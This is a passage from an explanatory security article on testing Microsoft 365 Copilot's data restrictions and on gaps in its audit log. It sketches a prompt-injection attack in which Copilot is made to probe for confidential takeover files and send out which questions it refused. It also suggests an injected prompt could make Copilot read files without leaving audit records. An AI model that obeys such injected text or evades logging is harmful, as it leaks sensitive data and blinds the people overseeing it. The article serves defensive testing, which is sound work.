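The test account must have permission to open the file. Otherwise, SharePoint's ordinary permission check would keep the file from Copilot, and the test would not show whether RCD works. It is useful to test with at least two such accounts, one that has recently opened the file and one that has not, because RCD used to treat them differently. The training page also recommends that the person observing Copilot should not be able to change the policy.

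The tester should plant a different fact in each mail folder, in SharePoint and in OneDrive, and use files as well as messages. Throughout January 2026, a test that used only a labelled message in the inbox would have passed, even though Copilot was summarising labelled messages in Sent Items and Drafts. To test the external-email condition, Office 365 for IT Pros suggests sending a message with a distinctive title or content from an outside address. Having a colleague forward a second message would show whether the gap for forwarded email is real.

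A file that is safe in one application can be exposed in another. Microsoft's audit log documentation lists nearly 40 places where people use a version of Copilot, including Word, Teams and Whiteboard. Even a test with six storage places, eight entry points, two accounts and one control for every restricted item would require 192 questions, so most organisations will have to automate the test or choose the combinations that matter most.

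Covering more combinations is usually better than repeating the same question. A bug that skips the check for a whole folder should show up almost at once, provided that somebody asks about that folder. Intermittent faults take more repetition to find. If a fault exposes text in one answer out of ten, there is about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten tests will all miss it, and it takes 29 tests to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

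Tests of the restrictions need repeating because updates add routes to data that earlier tests did not cover. Microsoft's *Chat now supports new file types in search grounding* (2025) announced that Copilot Chat would answer questions about more kinds of files, including ZIP archives and MP4 videos. Microsoft's *Improved capabilities for files with Copilot in OneDrive Web* (2026) announced a new way to question files without opening them, in a preview that is on unless the customer opts out. An organisation could run its full set of test questions after such an announcement, and a small set every week to look for bugs, which Microsoft doesn't announce in advance.

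### When a refusal gives something away

In Redmond's test the DLP rule worked, but Copilot's refusal still confirmed that Project Bunny existed. When a file is about a planned merger or redundancies, the plan's existence can be the most sensitive fact in it.

The employee who asks usually has permission to open the item, so she learns nothing from the reply that she couldn't find out herself. An attacker could learn more by injecting a prompt that makes Copilot ask whether the company has confidential files about each of ten possible takeover targets, then send out which questions were refused. Those ten answers could distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of targets without revealing any document's text. The attacker would still need a working exfiltration channel.

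RCD avoids this when it works, because Copilot finds nothing and has nothing to refuse. But an employee may then conclude that no contract exists and negotiate a new one. One compromise is a general notice that results are restricted. Microsoft's *Why am I seeing limited results?* tells users under the older allow list that an administrator has restricted which sites appear, without naming any of them. This warns employees that an empty answer may be incomplete, but doesn't let an attacker tell a hidden file from one that doesn't exist.

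### What the audit log can and cannot show

Microsoft's audit log can show failures that don't appear in Copilot's answers. Copilot may retrieve the Project Bunny file but leave the deposit out of its reply, so the test seems to pass even though the text reached the context. According to Microsoft, the log records who asked, when and in which application, along with the files and emails that Copilot accessed, their labels and any policy that blocked them. A tester can export these records and filter them for the planted files.

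The log contains identifiers for each message, not the wording of the question or the answer. It can show that Copilot read a file but not whether the file's contents reached the user. An investigator needs other records to establish that, such as the copies of Copilot conversations that Microsoft keeps in users' mailboxes for compliance.

The log's record of changes to RCD settings helps an organisation find out who exposed a site and why, but it can't show whether Copilot's search applied the settings between changes.

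New controls may not produce records at first. When Microsoft previewed the DLP rule for labelled emails in 2025, the preview had no alerts, audit records or simulation mode. Microsoft's documentation now lists alerts and simulation as supported. The external-email condition is still in preview, so administrators should check what it records before relying on the log to monitor it.

Even an established log can miss events. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file without leaving a record of it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he could trigger the fault with any file the user could open by asking Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it. The log entry then did not name the file. The fault could also occur by accident, and Korman had found it while testing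 something else.

Microsoft rated the flaw important and completed a fix on 17 August 2025, but told Korman it did not plan to notify customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year before. heise online's *AI assistant* points out that a bribed or overly curious employee could have exploited it. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident, although it describes no specific harm. An injected prompt could presumably have included the same request to remove the evidence of what it took.

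Redmond repeated Korman's request after the fix. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that Copilot summarised the document without a link, and this time the log named the files it had consulted. This shows that the fix worked for that request in one organisation. The fix doesn't restore the records missing from before August 2025, so an empty log from that period is weak evidence that Copilot did not read a file.

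A repaired log can fail again. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) tested whether Microsoft recorded changes to custom agents. The researchers changed an agent's settings, waited 24 hours and searched the log. Four kinds of change were missing, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off the record of its conversations. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an agent to anonymous users without leaving a record. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four by October 2025, but in November Datadog found that two were missing again. Logging of those two was still unreliable in March 2026, when Microsoft said it could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software, but its test is simple enough for customers to repeat.

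The tester therefore also needs to check the log for missing entries. While testing the restrictions, they can ask Copilot to summarise 20 unrestricted files, half of them without a link, and count how many appear in the log. If two are missing, a restricted file's absence from the log doesn't prove that Copilot never accessed it. Redmond also compared the audit record with the compliance record in his mailbox, which listed the files separately. Both records come from Microsoft and could share a fault, so the tester should keep an independent copy of every question and answer.
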